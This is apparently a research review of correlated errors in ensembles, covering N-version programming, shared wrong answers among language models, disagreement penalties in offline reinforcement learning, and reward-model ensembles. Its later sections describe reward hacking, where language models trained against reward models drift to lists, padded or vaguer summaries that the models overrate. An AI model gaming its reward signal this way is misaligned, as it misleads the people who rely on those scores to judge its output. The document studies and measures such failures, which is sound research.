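With $V = 100$, the formulas give these values:

| Correlation | Expected spread | Error variance of the average, 5 members | 50 members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 60 | 51 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 92 | 90 | 90 |

The members are equally accurate in every row. As the correlation rises, the spread falls and the error of the average grows, so someone who looked only at the spread would most trust the set whose average has the largest error. Going from 5 members to 50 removes 90% of the error variance in the first row but only 2% in the last.

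The spread alone does not show whether members are accurate or have correlated errors. A spread of 10 could come from members with independent errors and an error variance of $V = 10$ each, or from members with $V = 100$ and an error correlation of 0.9. For five members, the error variance of the average is 2 in the first case and 92 in the second.

### More members can make unanimity less reliable

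For yes-or-no answers, a small example shows what correlation does to unanimity. Suppose each member is wrong on 10% of inputs, and half of those errors have a common cause that makes every member wrong. On the remaining 95% of inputs, each member slips independently with probability $0.05/0.95$, or about 5.3%, which brings its total error rate to 10%. All $M$ members are right with probability

$$0.95 \times \left(1 - \frac{0.05}{0.95}\right)^M,$$

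and all are wrong with probability 5%, plus a tiny amount for the cases in which they all slip at once.

| Members | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Share of unanimous answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.3% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 72.5% | 5.0% | 6.5% |
| 20 | 32.2% | 5.0% | 13.4% |
| 50 | 6.4% | 5.0% | 44.0% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 5.0% | 92.1% |

If all the errors were independent, only about one in 59,000 unanimous answers from five members would be wrong. With the common cause, about one in 15 is wrong. Adding members raises this fraction because independent errors break up unanimity on correct answers but never on the shared errors. The fifty-member set makes no more mistakes than the five-member set, but its members agree less often when they are right.

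A less strict rule avoids most of this problem. If the system accepts an answer with up to five dissenters out of 50, about 5.2% of the accepted answers are wrong. But no rule that accepts unanimous answers can bring that error rate below 5%, because the shared errors alone make up 5% of all inputs.

Disagreement also flags the wrong inputs in this example. With five members, the majority vote is wrong on 6.5% of the inputs where the members are unanimous, but on only 0.6% of those where they disagree. This result depends on the sharp division between inputs that every member gets wrong and inputs that are equally easy for every member. Difficulty usually varies more gradually, and then the majority is more likely to be wrong on inputs that some members get wrong.

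### Programs written from one specification

Software engineers faced this problem decades before deep ensembles. In N-version programming, several teams independently write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and compares their outputs. By the 1980s, some critical systems ran two versions and checked for disagreement. On the Airbus A310, the slat and flap control disconnected if its two programs' outputs differed by more than a set amount. Swedish State Railways switched signals to red when its two programs disagreed. Engineers calculated reliability by assuming that versions fail independently, so they expected two programs that each fail once in 1,000 runs to fail together once in a million.

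*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tests whether different versions of a program fail independently. Knight and Leveson point out that two earlier experiments had treated an output as correct whenever both versions agreed, which would have hidden any error the versions shared. They therefore compared every output with that of a separate "gold" program, which had already run on several million test cases.

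Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. The finished versions then ran on one million further tests.

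Six versions never failed, and the others were right on more than 99% of the tests, but eight versions failed at once on some tests. If the versions had failed independently, the chance of this happening at least once in the million tests would have been less than one in ten billion, even at the highest failure rates the published figures allow. Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, quotes the experimenters' conclusion that a model based on independence "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level."

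Some of these joint failures may not have been shared errors in the sense used here. Each test produced 241 values, and a version failed if any of them differed from the gold program's. Two versions could therefore fail the same test with different wrong outputs, and comparing their outputs would have revealed an error. Knight and Leveson also acknowledge that a fault common to all 28 programs, including the gold one, would have gone unnoticed, though they think such a fault very unlikely.

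### Hard inputs are enough to correlate failures

Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts of the problem had given them most difficulty, and the answers were surprisingly similar. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, show that this is enough to make failures coincide. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all programs that programmers might write for a specification that fail on input $x$. If we pick two programs independently, both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over the inputs that users supply, the probability of a joint failure is

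$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\theta]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term is the rate of joint failure that would occur if failures were independent, and the second is the variance in difficulty. Eckhardt and Lee prove that failures are independent only if every input is equally difficult, apart from inputs that practically never occur. When difficulty varies, programs tend to fail together even if their programmers didn't copy from each other or consult the same book.

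Suppose the failure rate $\theta$ is 2% on half the inputs and 18% on the other half, for an average of 10%. Two versions then fail together on 1.64% of inputs, instead of the 1% expected under independence. Five versions fail together on 94 inputs per million instead of 10. A moderate excess for pairs can therefore mean a large excess for whole sets, and Eckhardt and Lee doubt that a single correlation coefficient can adequately describe coincident failures. The common cause in the unanimity example is an extreme case of the same model, with $\theta$ equal to 1 on 5% of inputs and about 5.3% on the rest.

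Their formula for majority voting also implies a limit on what adding versions can achieve. As the number of versions grows, the vote becomes almost certain to be right on inputs where $\theta$ is below one half and almost certain to be wrong on inputs where it is above. The vote's failure rate therefore approaches the share of inputs on which most programmers would fail.

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all versions come from one population of programmers. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends their model to versions from different development methods and finds that this diversity lowers the probability of simultaneous failure. With two methods, the variance in the formula becomes the covariance between their difficulties, which is small if the methods tend to fail on different inputs. The model also applies to neural networks if $\theta(x)$ is the share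 of possible training runs whose network gives the wrong answer at $x$. Networks that differ only in their seeds then correspond to versions from one population of programmers, and networks with different designs and data correspond to versions from different development methods.

### Wrong answers that language models share

Writing several versions of a program used to be expensive. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have cut the cost so much that people have started experimenting with many versions again. Whether this helps depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

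Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
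| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The chance level assumes that models choose at random among the wrong options. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even models with nothing in common should agree more often than chance. But a plausible wrong option still causes shared errors in an ensemble, whether or not the models have anything in common.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on their errors, and so did more accurate models. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts 60% agreement on Helm, rising to 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate. On HuggingFace, the same change raises the prediction only from 40% to 45%. Accurate models make fewer errors, so they don't necessarily share more errors in total. Their remaining errors may be concentrated on questions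 with one especially tempting option, or on questions whose official answer is wrong. If the official answer is wrong and two models both give the true answer, they are counted as sharing an error.

Kim and colleagues also show that when one language model grades others without an answer key, it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. It therefore overrates models that are less accurate than itself.

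Newer models still share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time, although the chance level is higher for some ways of counting agreement.

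The individual models' accuracy ranged from 58% to 91%. One can use these figures to calculate what would have happened if the models had erred independently.

| Result for 15 models | Observed | Expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that all models got right | 95 | 3 |
| Questions that all models got wrong | 5 | 0.0000001 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 84% | about 98% |

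The vote did worse than the best single model, which scored 91%, although at least one model was right on 98% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues attribute this to correlated errors. The last column includes the weaker models and still gives 98%, which counts against the alternative explanation that they outvoted the stronger ones.

Unanimous answers were nevertheless more likely to be correct in this test. The average model was wrong on 25% of the questions. The 15 models were unanimous on at most 100 questions, of which at most five were wrong, so no more than 5% of their unanimous answers were errors. Eckhardt and Lee's model explains this as well, because easy questions make models right together just as hard ones make them wrong together. However, all 15 models agreed on only about a third of the questions.

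Flaws in the test caused some of the shared errors. Several of the hardest questions referred to a document the models did not have, and another depended on a court ruling too recent for their training data. One had a contradictory answer option, "thirty percent (10%)". Of the five questions every model missed, one lacked its document, and Manrique and colleagues list another as ambiguous.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) ran 38 models five times on each question in ten benchmarks and compared the answers of every pair of models. Among the comparisons in which at least one answer was wrong, they counted how often both models gave the same wrong answer. They calculated the chance level for each pair from the two models' error rates and how often the other 36 models' wrong answers matched on the same questions.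 This baseline allows for some wrong options being more tempting than others.

Suppose two models are each wrong 40% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 16% of comparisons and at least one is wrong in 64%, so both are wrong in a quarter of the comparisons where at least one is. If two wrong answers match half the time by chance, the models would give the same wrong answer in 12.5% of those comparisons. An observed rate of 25% would then be 12.5 points above chance, out of a possible 87.5, which gives a score of 0.14.

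On this scale, pairs of models with the most similar writing averaged 0.167, while those with the least similar writing averaged 0.086. Tieman and Markou measured this similarity by how much a compression program could shorten two models' texts when it processed them together, correcting for how often each character code occurs. Similarity of meaning made almost no difference, with scores of 0.141 and 0.139 at the two extremes. The link between writing patterns and shared errors appeared on all ten benchmarks but was weak. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing dissimilar models makes an ensemble more accurate.

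Even the most dissimilar pairs thus shared more wrong answers than this baseline predicts. The baseline assumes that the two models' errors are independent of each other, so part of the excess could arise simply because some questions are harder than others. Tieman and Markou acknowledge that their measure doesn't distinguish between missing the same questions and choosing the same wrong answer.

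### Forecasts of the same event

Error correlations are harder to interpret when the outcome is partly random. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average pairwise correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three models work as "a single oracle with noise".

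Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Every forecaster's error on a question includes the same outcome, and this alone creates a correlation. Suppose each event is a fair coin toss, and two forecasters each give 50% plus an independent mistake with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The outcome contributes a variance of 0.25 to each error, and the mistake adds 0.01. The correlation between the errors is $0.25/0.26 = 0.96$, even though the mistakes are independent.

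Random outcomes cannot explain all of Spiro's result, however. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The product of two models' errors averaged about 0.14. The human forecasters on Metaculus had an average squared error of 0.084, which is an upper limit on the randomness that remained given what they knew. By this rough calculation, at least 0.05 of the 0.14 must come from misjudgements the models shared. Some of these may be due to missing information and not poor reasoning, because the human forecasters could follow the news while a question was open, and the models had only its title and background.

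Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, compare the forecasts themselves, which avoids the problem of the shared outcome. Working at a forecasting company, they tested five newer models on 113 questions and found that most of the leading models gave very similar probabilities. Similar forecasts do no harm when they are right, so the team also scored every way of dividing five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one. The best combination used four models. Grok 4 ranked only third in accuracy, but leaving it out worsened the results most because its forecasts were less like the others. However, the team chose the best combination on the same 113 questions they used to score it, and they report no confidence intervals.

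### When average disagreement matches average error

Some of the best results for predicting error from disagreement come from averaging over many inputs. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) reported that the share of test inputs on which two trained networks disagree is often close to their test error. The networks had the same architecture and could even have the same training data, differing only in the randomness of training. If this held everywhere, engineers could estimate a network's error rate without labeled test data by training it twice and comparing the predictions.

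Jiang and colleagues proved that the disagreement rate between two runs equals the error rate of a single run, on average, if the ensemble of all possible training runs is calibrated. In a calibrated ensemble, for instance, when 80% of the runs vote for a label, that label is right 80% of the time. With two classes, two random runs disagree on such an input with probability $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$. A single run is wrong with probability 0.2 where the popular label is right and 0.8 where it is wrong, so its error rate across such inputs is $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$.

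The same condition requires a label to be right whenever every run votes for it, so exact calibration rules out shared errors by assumption.

Models can share many errors even when their average disagreement is close to their average error rate. In the unanimity example above, two members disagree on 9.5% of inputs, and each is wrong on 10%. Disagreement therefore estimates the error rate closely, yet half of all errors are shared, and 44% of unanimous answers from 50 members are wrong. The averages match because two calibration errors nearly cancel. The majority answer is right more often than its share of the votes when a few members dissent, and less often when all members agree.

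The disagreement rate does not always match the error rate either. The ResNet-50s of D'Amour and colleagues disagreed on 16% of ImageNet photographs and were wrong on 24%. In a 2022 note on the paper by Jiang and colleagues, Kirsch and Gal object that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when an error estimate is most useful. They add that checking the calibration on new data requires labels, which the method was meant to make unnecessary.

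When many networks' accuracy on shifted data is plotted against their accuracy on familiar data, the points often lie close to a straight line after a suitable rescaling. In 2022, Baek, Jiang and colleagues found that when they do, the agreement between pairs of networks also lies on a line with almost the same slope and intercept, a pattern called agreement-on-the-line. Agreement can be measured without labels, so an engineer can fit the agreement line and use it to estimate a network's accuracy on the shifted data from its known accuracy on familiar data. This method doesn't require disagreement to equal error.

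This method can give a good estimate even when the networks share many errors, if accuracy and agreement change together under the shift. Baek and colleagues also found that when agreement does not follow a line, accuracy usually doesn't either. This gives the engineer only a partial check, because agreement doesn't depend on the correct labels. The method relies on shifts in practice behaving like those researchers have tested. It also estimates an average and does not identify which inputs the networks get wrong.

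### When different models catch confident errors

To flag individual answers that may be wrong, many developers ask one language model the same question several times and check whether its answers agree. This fails when the model repeats the same mistake. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) also compares the model's answers with those of other models, using five models of similar size (7 to 9 billion parameters) from different developers.

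Let $S_{\text{self}}$ be the average similarity in meaning among one model's own answers, and $S_{\text{cross}}$ the average similarity between its answers and those of the whole set. Hamidieh and colleagues add two terms:

$$\underbrace{(1 - S_{\text{self}})}_{\text{inconsistency}} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{self}} - S_{\text{cross}})}_{\text{disagreement across models}} = 1 - S_{\text{cross}}.$$

If a model always gives the same answer, $S_{\text{self}}$ is 1 and the first term is zero. If its similarity to the set's answers is 0.4, the second term is 0.6, and the combined score indicates uncertainty that repeated sampling alone would miss.

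Among the 5% of answers on which the models were most consistent, they found more disagreement across models for the wrong answers than for the right ones. They then tested the combined score on ten tasks, including factual questions, translation and summarization. Their main measure is the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one, which is 0.5 for a useless score. With the same number of samples, the combined score beat self-consistency on average on every task, by up to 0.15. On a set of factual questions, it raised this probability from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

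The practical gains were more modest. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents, the models answered only the 80% of questions with the lowest uncertainty. Using the combined score raised accuracy on the questions they answered from 66% to 69%, so nearly a third of their answers were still wrong.

These results fit the correlation arithmetic. Repeated samples from one model differ only through random sampling, while models from different developers also differ in some of their training data and methods, which lowers the correlation. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that disagreement will underestimate uncertainty if the models have similar training data or architectural biases.

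The method also requires right answers to resemble each other more than wrong ones do. It worked best on tasks with a single correct answer, where right answers are much the same and wrong ones tend to differ. It worked less well on summarization, where good answers can differ widely.

The measured gains also call for caution because Hamidieh and colleagues used another language model, Llama 3 70B, to judge which answers were correct. If this judge shares an error with the five models, as Kim and colleagues' results suggest will sometimes happen, it may mark their unanimous wrong answer as right. A failure of the disagreement signal would then count as a success. It is hard to say how often this happened, but a judge that can compare each answer with a reference answer should be less vulnerable than one that relies on its own knowledge.

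How much models' wrong answers differ depends partly on how many wrong options a question has. On a yes-or-no question, models that are all wrong must agree. If models chose independently among equally likely wrong options, five models that were all wrong would choose the same one once in 81 times with three options, and once in 6,561 times with nine. Most of the HuggingFace questions had nine wrong options, yet pairs of models that were both wrong still chose the same one 42% of the time.

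## Why optimising against a set of models seeks out their shared errors

The failure rates in the previous section come from fixed lists of questions, but an agent that plans with a set of models chooses its own inputs. It compares many possible actions and takes the one with the highest predicted value, so it is more likely to choose an action whose value the models overestimate. If the agent penalizes disagreement between the models, it avoids many of these overestimates, but not the ones that all the models share.

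### Learning to act from a fixed record

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour, such as a hospital's treatment records, and cannot test actions in its environment while it learns. One approach is to train models on the record to predict the next state and the reward, then let the agent practise in them. The models are unreliable where the record is thin, and practice leads the agent towards behaviour that earns more reward in the models than it would in the environment. Kidambi and colleagues (2020) call this model exploitation in *MOReL*. When they trained simulated robots this way without any safeguard, performance in the actual environment often rose at first and then fell after a few hundred updates.

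A common safeguard is to subtract a penalty from the predicted reward, as Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) do in *MOPO*. For a state $s$ and an action $a$, the agent practises with the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ estimates how wrong the model is, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Yu and colleagues prove that if $u$ is never smaller than the true model error, the penalized return is a lower bound on the real one. The proof adds up the effect of the model's error at every step and shows that the penalties cover the total.

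The penalty in the proof can be almost as large as the highest reward available in one step, even when the model's error is only 1%. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward one step later counts for 99% as much. No return can then exceed 100. If the model puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next states, it can overestimate the value of the future by up to 1, so the penalty is 0.99 after discounting. In practice, engineers choose $\lambda$ by trial.

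They also have no $u$ that meets the condition. The practical version of MOPO trains an ensemble in which each member predicts an average outcome and a noise level, and the highest noise level becomes the penalty. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees". It isn't strictly a measure of disagreement, though many later versions use one. It may even respond to some shared errors, because misfit raises the predicted noise level, as it did for the straight line. But this only works where the record reveals the misfit, since the noise level is itself a guess elsewhere.

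MOReL does use disagreement. It computes the largest difference between any two members' predictions $f_i$ and $f_j$ of the next state,

$$\mathrm{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j} \lVert f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a) \rVert,$$

and if this exceeds a threshold, it ends the plan in a "HALT" state with a very low reward. In the theory, the agent may treat a state and action as known only if the model's error there is guaranteed to be at most $\alpha$. The practical version replaces this guarantee with agreement within a deep ensemble of four networks. If all four make the same wrong prediction, the difference is zero and MOReL treats the prediction as known.

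Small errors also add up over a long plan. With rewards between −1 and 1 and the same discounting, the maximum possible return is 100, and Kidambi and colleagues' theorem allows an error of 0.001 per step to inflate the predicted return by about 20.

*Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes practitioners as using ensemble heuristics to "set an upper bound on the true error of the model". But disagreement gives only a lower bound on the members' error, as shown earlier.

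These methods still often work well. In one test, Yu and colleagues gave the agent records of a simulated animal running and asked it to make the animal jump. The best recorded attempt would have scored 1,809 on the new task. An agent trained without the penalty scored 2,971, and one trained with it scored 4,017. MOReL beat the best earlier methods in 12 of 20 settings. In the runs that Kidambi and colleagues plotted, its predicted return never rose far above the real return. These agents evidently seldom encountered large shared overestimates.

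MOPO scored only 24 on a record that included expert behaviour by a simulated one-legged hopper, while simply imitating the record scored 112. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to match an expert whose behaviour is in the record, although in theory well-calibrated uncertainty should prevent this. Shared errors, a penalty of the wrong size or unstable training could each cause a low score, and the score alone doesn't show which did.

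### Two actions

Suppose action A is worth 5 and every member predicts 5, while action B is worth 1 and every member predicts 9. The members agree about both actions, so the penalty is zero for both, whatever multiple of the disagreement is used, and the agent picks B. An agent that judges each action by its lowest prediction also picks B. The table adds a third action, C, which is also worth 1 and has the same average prediction as B, but the members disagree about it.

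| Action | True value | Members' predictions | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Lowest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 1 | 1, 9, 17 | 9 | 2.5 | 1 |

The penalty lowers C below A, as intended. A larger penalty would lower C further but leave B at 9. MOReL would also end any plan that uses C but allow one that uses B. Judging by the lowest prediction protects the agent only if at least one model in the set is close enough to the truth. The guarantees for cautious agents that can ask a mentor for help need a similar condition.

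### What survives the search

Even rare shared errors can determine what the agent does. Suppose that, out of 10,000 possible plans, all the models greatly overestimate 5 and only some models overestimate another 95. A check of 100 random plans would miss all 5 shared errors about 95% of the time. But if the penalty for disagreement eliminates the other 95, shared errors rise from 5% of the overestimated plans to 100%. If those 5 plans still outscore every good plan, the agent will choose one of them.

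The same thing happens less dramatically when every plan has some error. Suppose the plans' true values have mean 0 and variance 1. Each member's prediction is the plan's true value plus a shared error with variance 1 and an individual error with variance 2, so the members' errors have a correlation of only one third. If all these quantities are independent and normally distributed, the best-looking of 1,000 plans has the following average values.

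| Plans ranked by | Predicted value | True value | Shared error | Individual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 6.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Average of very many models | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 |

The ensemble is worth having because it finds a better plan than one model does and overestimates that plan's value by less. But all of the remaining overestimate comes from shared error, which is larger than it was with one model. The models' individual errors no longer affect the ranking, so true value and shared error both have more influence on which plan is chosen. Subtracting a multiple of the disagreement doesn't change the choice here, because with so many models the disagreement is practically the same for every plan.

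Searching a million plans instead of 1,000 raises the average shared error of the winning plan to 3.4, while the ensemble members disagree no more than before. The plan's true value also rises to 3.4, so more search still helps in this example. More search can do harm when very large errors are more common than very good plans, because the highest scores then come mostly from errors.

An agent that is optimistic instead of cautious can exploit the errors of individual models, which a cautious agent avoids. In *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues (2020) find that agents that favour the most promising predictions in order to explore can fixate on the least accurate models in their ensemble. However, an agent that explores can try action B and see that it is worth 1, while an offline agent finds out only after it is deployed.

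### Do the penalties track real errors?

Lu, Ball and colleagues (*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) compared several penalties with the true model error, which they could measure because a simulator supplied the correct next state. They first trained models on one dataset and tested them on datasets of other behaviour in the same environment.

For a second test, they trained agents inside the models for 500 rounds without a penalty. They then selected the agents whose returns the models overestimated most and replayed those agents' imagined steps in the simulator. The table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the true error, which is 1 if the penalty ranks the steps in the same order as their true errors and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. HalfCheetah and Hopper are simulated running and hopping robots.

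| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other records | HalfCheetah, agents' own plans | Hopper, other records | Hopper, agents' own plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest noise level (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest difference between members (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

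The third penalty, which combines disagreement with the noise levels, did best overall. When the data came from the agents' own planning, the three better penalties all lost about 0.2 on HalfCheetah but hardly changed on Hopper. Lu and colleagues conclude that researchers still need penalties that detect the errors planning produces.

The test may understate the problem, because these agents had trained without a penalty and had no incentive to avoid disagreement. An agent trained with the penalty would learn to avoid errors on which the members differ, and the penalty would probably predict the remaining errors less well. A correlation also summarises all the steps together, while a single badly overrated step with a low penalty can ruin a plan. Even so, Lu and colleagues found that larger penalties combined with longer imagined runs typically improved the agents' real performance.

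Recent work relies on the same premise. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses a MOPO-style penalty to train controllers for real robots. Nguyen and Wellman (2026), in *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, apply one to a bargaining game, using 500 to 2,000 recorded games as data. Their penalty is the largest difference between ensemble members' reward predictions, and they acknowledge that it assumes members will differ where the data are uninformative. Their method tended to find more stable solutions than the alternatives they tested, so players had less to gain by changing strategy.

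A shared underestimate can also do harm in a game. If every model in the set underestimates how much a player could gain by changing strategy, an unstable solution will look stable, and the models' agreement will make it look well supported.

### Reward models and the text that fools them

Developers of language models face the same problem when they use a *reward model*, which learns to score text as a person would from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. The simplest method is best-of-$n$, where the language model generates $n$ answers and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model itself so that it generates higher-scoring text. Developers usually add a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the original language model, which limits how far the text can change.

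Both methods search for high scores, and some text gets a high score only because the reward model is wrong. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimization. Combining several reward models is an obvious remedy, and Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Helping or Herding?*

They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in their random seed, which determined their starting weights and the sample of text they were trained on. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The five members of a *pretraining ensemble* come from different pretraining runs, while the members of a *fine-tuning ensemble* all come from the same run.

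The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out preference data. For the largest models, accuracy on Reddit post summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The reward models differed more when Eisenstein and colleagues used them to select text. In this table, one reward model picks the best of several summaries and other reward models score its choice.

| Summaries to choose from | Score from the model that chose | Score from models with the same pretraining | Score from models with different pretraining | Difference between the last two |
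|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 | 0.15 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 0.28 |

The last column shows the extra score that a summary gets from models with the same pretraining as the one that chose it. Models from the other runs were just as accurate on held-out data, so this extra score is probably mostly error. A fine-tuning ensemble cannot detect it as disagreement, because all its members come from the same pretraining run. The extra score is zero when there is only one candidate and grows with the number of candidates, as expected if selection favours shared errors. Errors common to all 25 models raise every score in a row, so they don't show up in the difference.

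Pretraining ensembles also selected better text. The next table shows how often a larger reward model scored the chosen text higher than text from the original language model. The reward models that chose the text each have 3 billion parameters, and the ensembles average their members' scores.

| Task | Single reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
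| Assistant answers, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Penalizing disagreement gave little or no further benefit. On the summaries, subtracting the standard deviation from the mean lowered the pretraining ensemble's win rate to 89.5%, and using the lowest score lowered it to 88.3%. With the smallest reward models, subtracting the standard deviation helped slightly (73.1% against 72.1%). Most of the benefit thus came from averaging, which cancels individual errors.

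Reinforcement learning searches much harder than best-of-$n$, and a weaker KL penalty lets it search further. These are the scores the larger reward model gave to assistant answers after training with the smallest reward models.

| Weight of the KL penalty | Single reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
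| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With the weakest KL penalty, the single model and the fine-tuning ensemble lost nearly all their gains, while the pretraining ensemble lost much less. When Eisenstein and colleagues used pretraining ensembles of larger reward models, weakening the penalty did not lower the score in this way.

But the evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the models it was judging, so it could share their errors. The team therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those preferences, to compare the texts. PaLM 2 also preferred the ensembles to single models, but its judgements showed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as the trained model moved further from the original.

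### The reward hacks that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that the language models had picked up during training with a pretraining ensemble:

- Assistant answers turned into lists. About 8% of answers in the preference data had this format, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After training, the share was roughly 50%.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the longest passage copied from the post doubled too.
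- Summaries of news articles, which the reward models scored for factual accuracy, became shorter and left out numbers. A summary that states very little contains few errors.

The habits seem to have different origins. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, so the reward models could learn both preferences from the data, and training then took both habits far beyond anything in that data. The preference data showed no such tendency for lists, so that habit must come from elsewhere, perhaps from pretraining or from some other feature that lists tend to have. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the text into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

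The list habit may not be an error that all five members share, since the rise to about 50% occurred with only three of them when each was used alone. The ensemble in this test averaged its members' scores, and a rule that penalized disagreement might have reduced the habit. The news summaries are stronger evidence of a shared error, because they became shorter and less specific with every member.

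Eisenstein and colleagues tracked these habits only for pretraining ensembles. The models in a fine-tuning ensemble have more in common, so these ensembles should be at least as vulnerable. On the news summaries, the two kinds of ensemble performed about equally well, and neither was much better than a single model. The team thinks this is because every reward model favoured the same simple strategy of writing very short summaries.

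### A more favourable result

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reported more optimistic results in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They compared averaging the members' scores with two cautious rules, one that takes the lowest score and one that subtracts the variance from the average. With best-of-$n$, neither cautious rule led to overoptimization with up to 12,500 answers per question, but averaging did when 25% of the training labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it.

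The difference probably comes mainly from the source of the labels. Coste and colleagues used synthetic preference labels, with a larger "gold" reward model standing in for human judgement. Whatever the gold model rewards counts as good, so if it and the ensemble both overrate long answers, a long answer counts as a success. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and inspected the text for odd patterns, so they could notice errors that a similar evaluator would share.

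The added label errors may also have favoured the ensemble. As with the mushroom photographs, random mistakes are less likely than systematic ones to push all members in the same direction. Human preferences can contain systematic errors, such as a slight preference for longer answers. Coste and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that cautious rules remove errors on which members differ, but much weaker evidence about errors the ensemble shares with its evaluator.

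Their result on the KL penalty fits this explanation. The penalty depends on how far the text has moved from the original model's, so it can hold back a change that all the reward models overrate without detecting any error. It also holds back real improvements.

### Cheaper ensembles and merged models

Five separate reward models take a lot of computation, so later work looked for ensembles that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compares three separate reward models with a single network that has three outputs, which share everything except their last layer. The two reached similar scores from a larger gold model. The extra differences between separate models may therefore add little. Or the gold model, which belongs to the same family, may miss the errors that those differences would help to correct.

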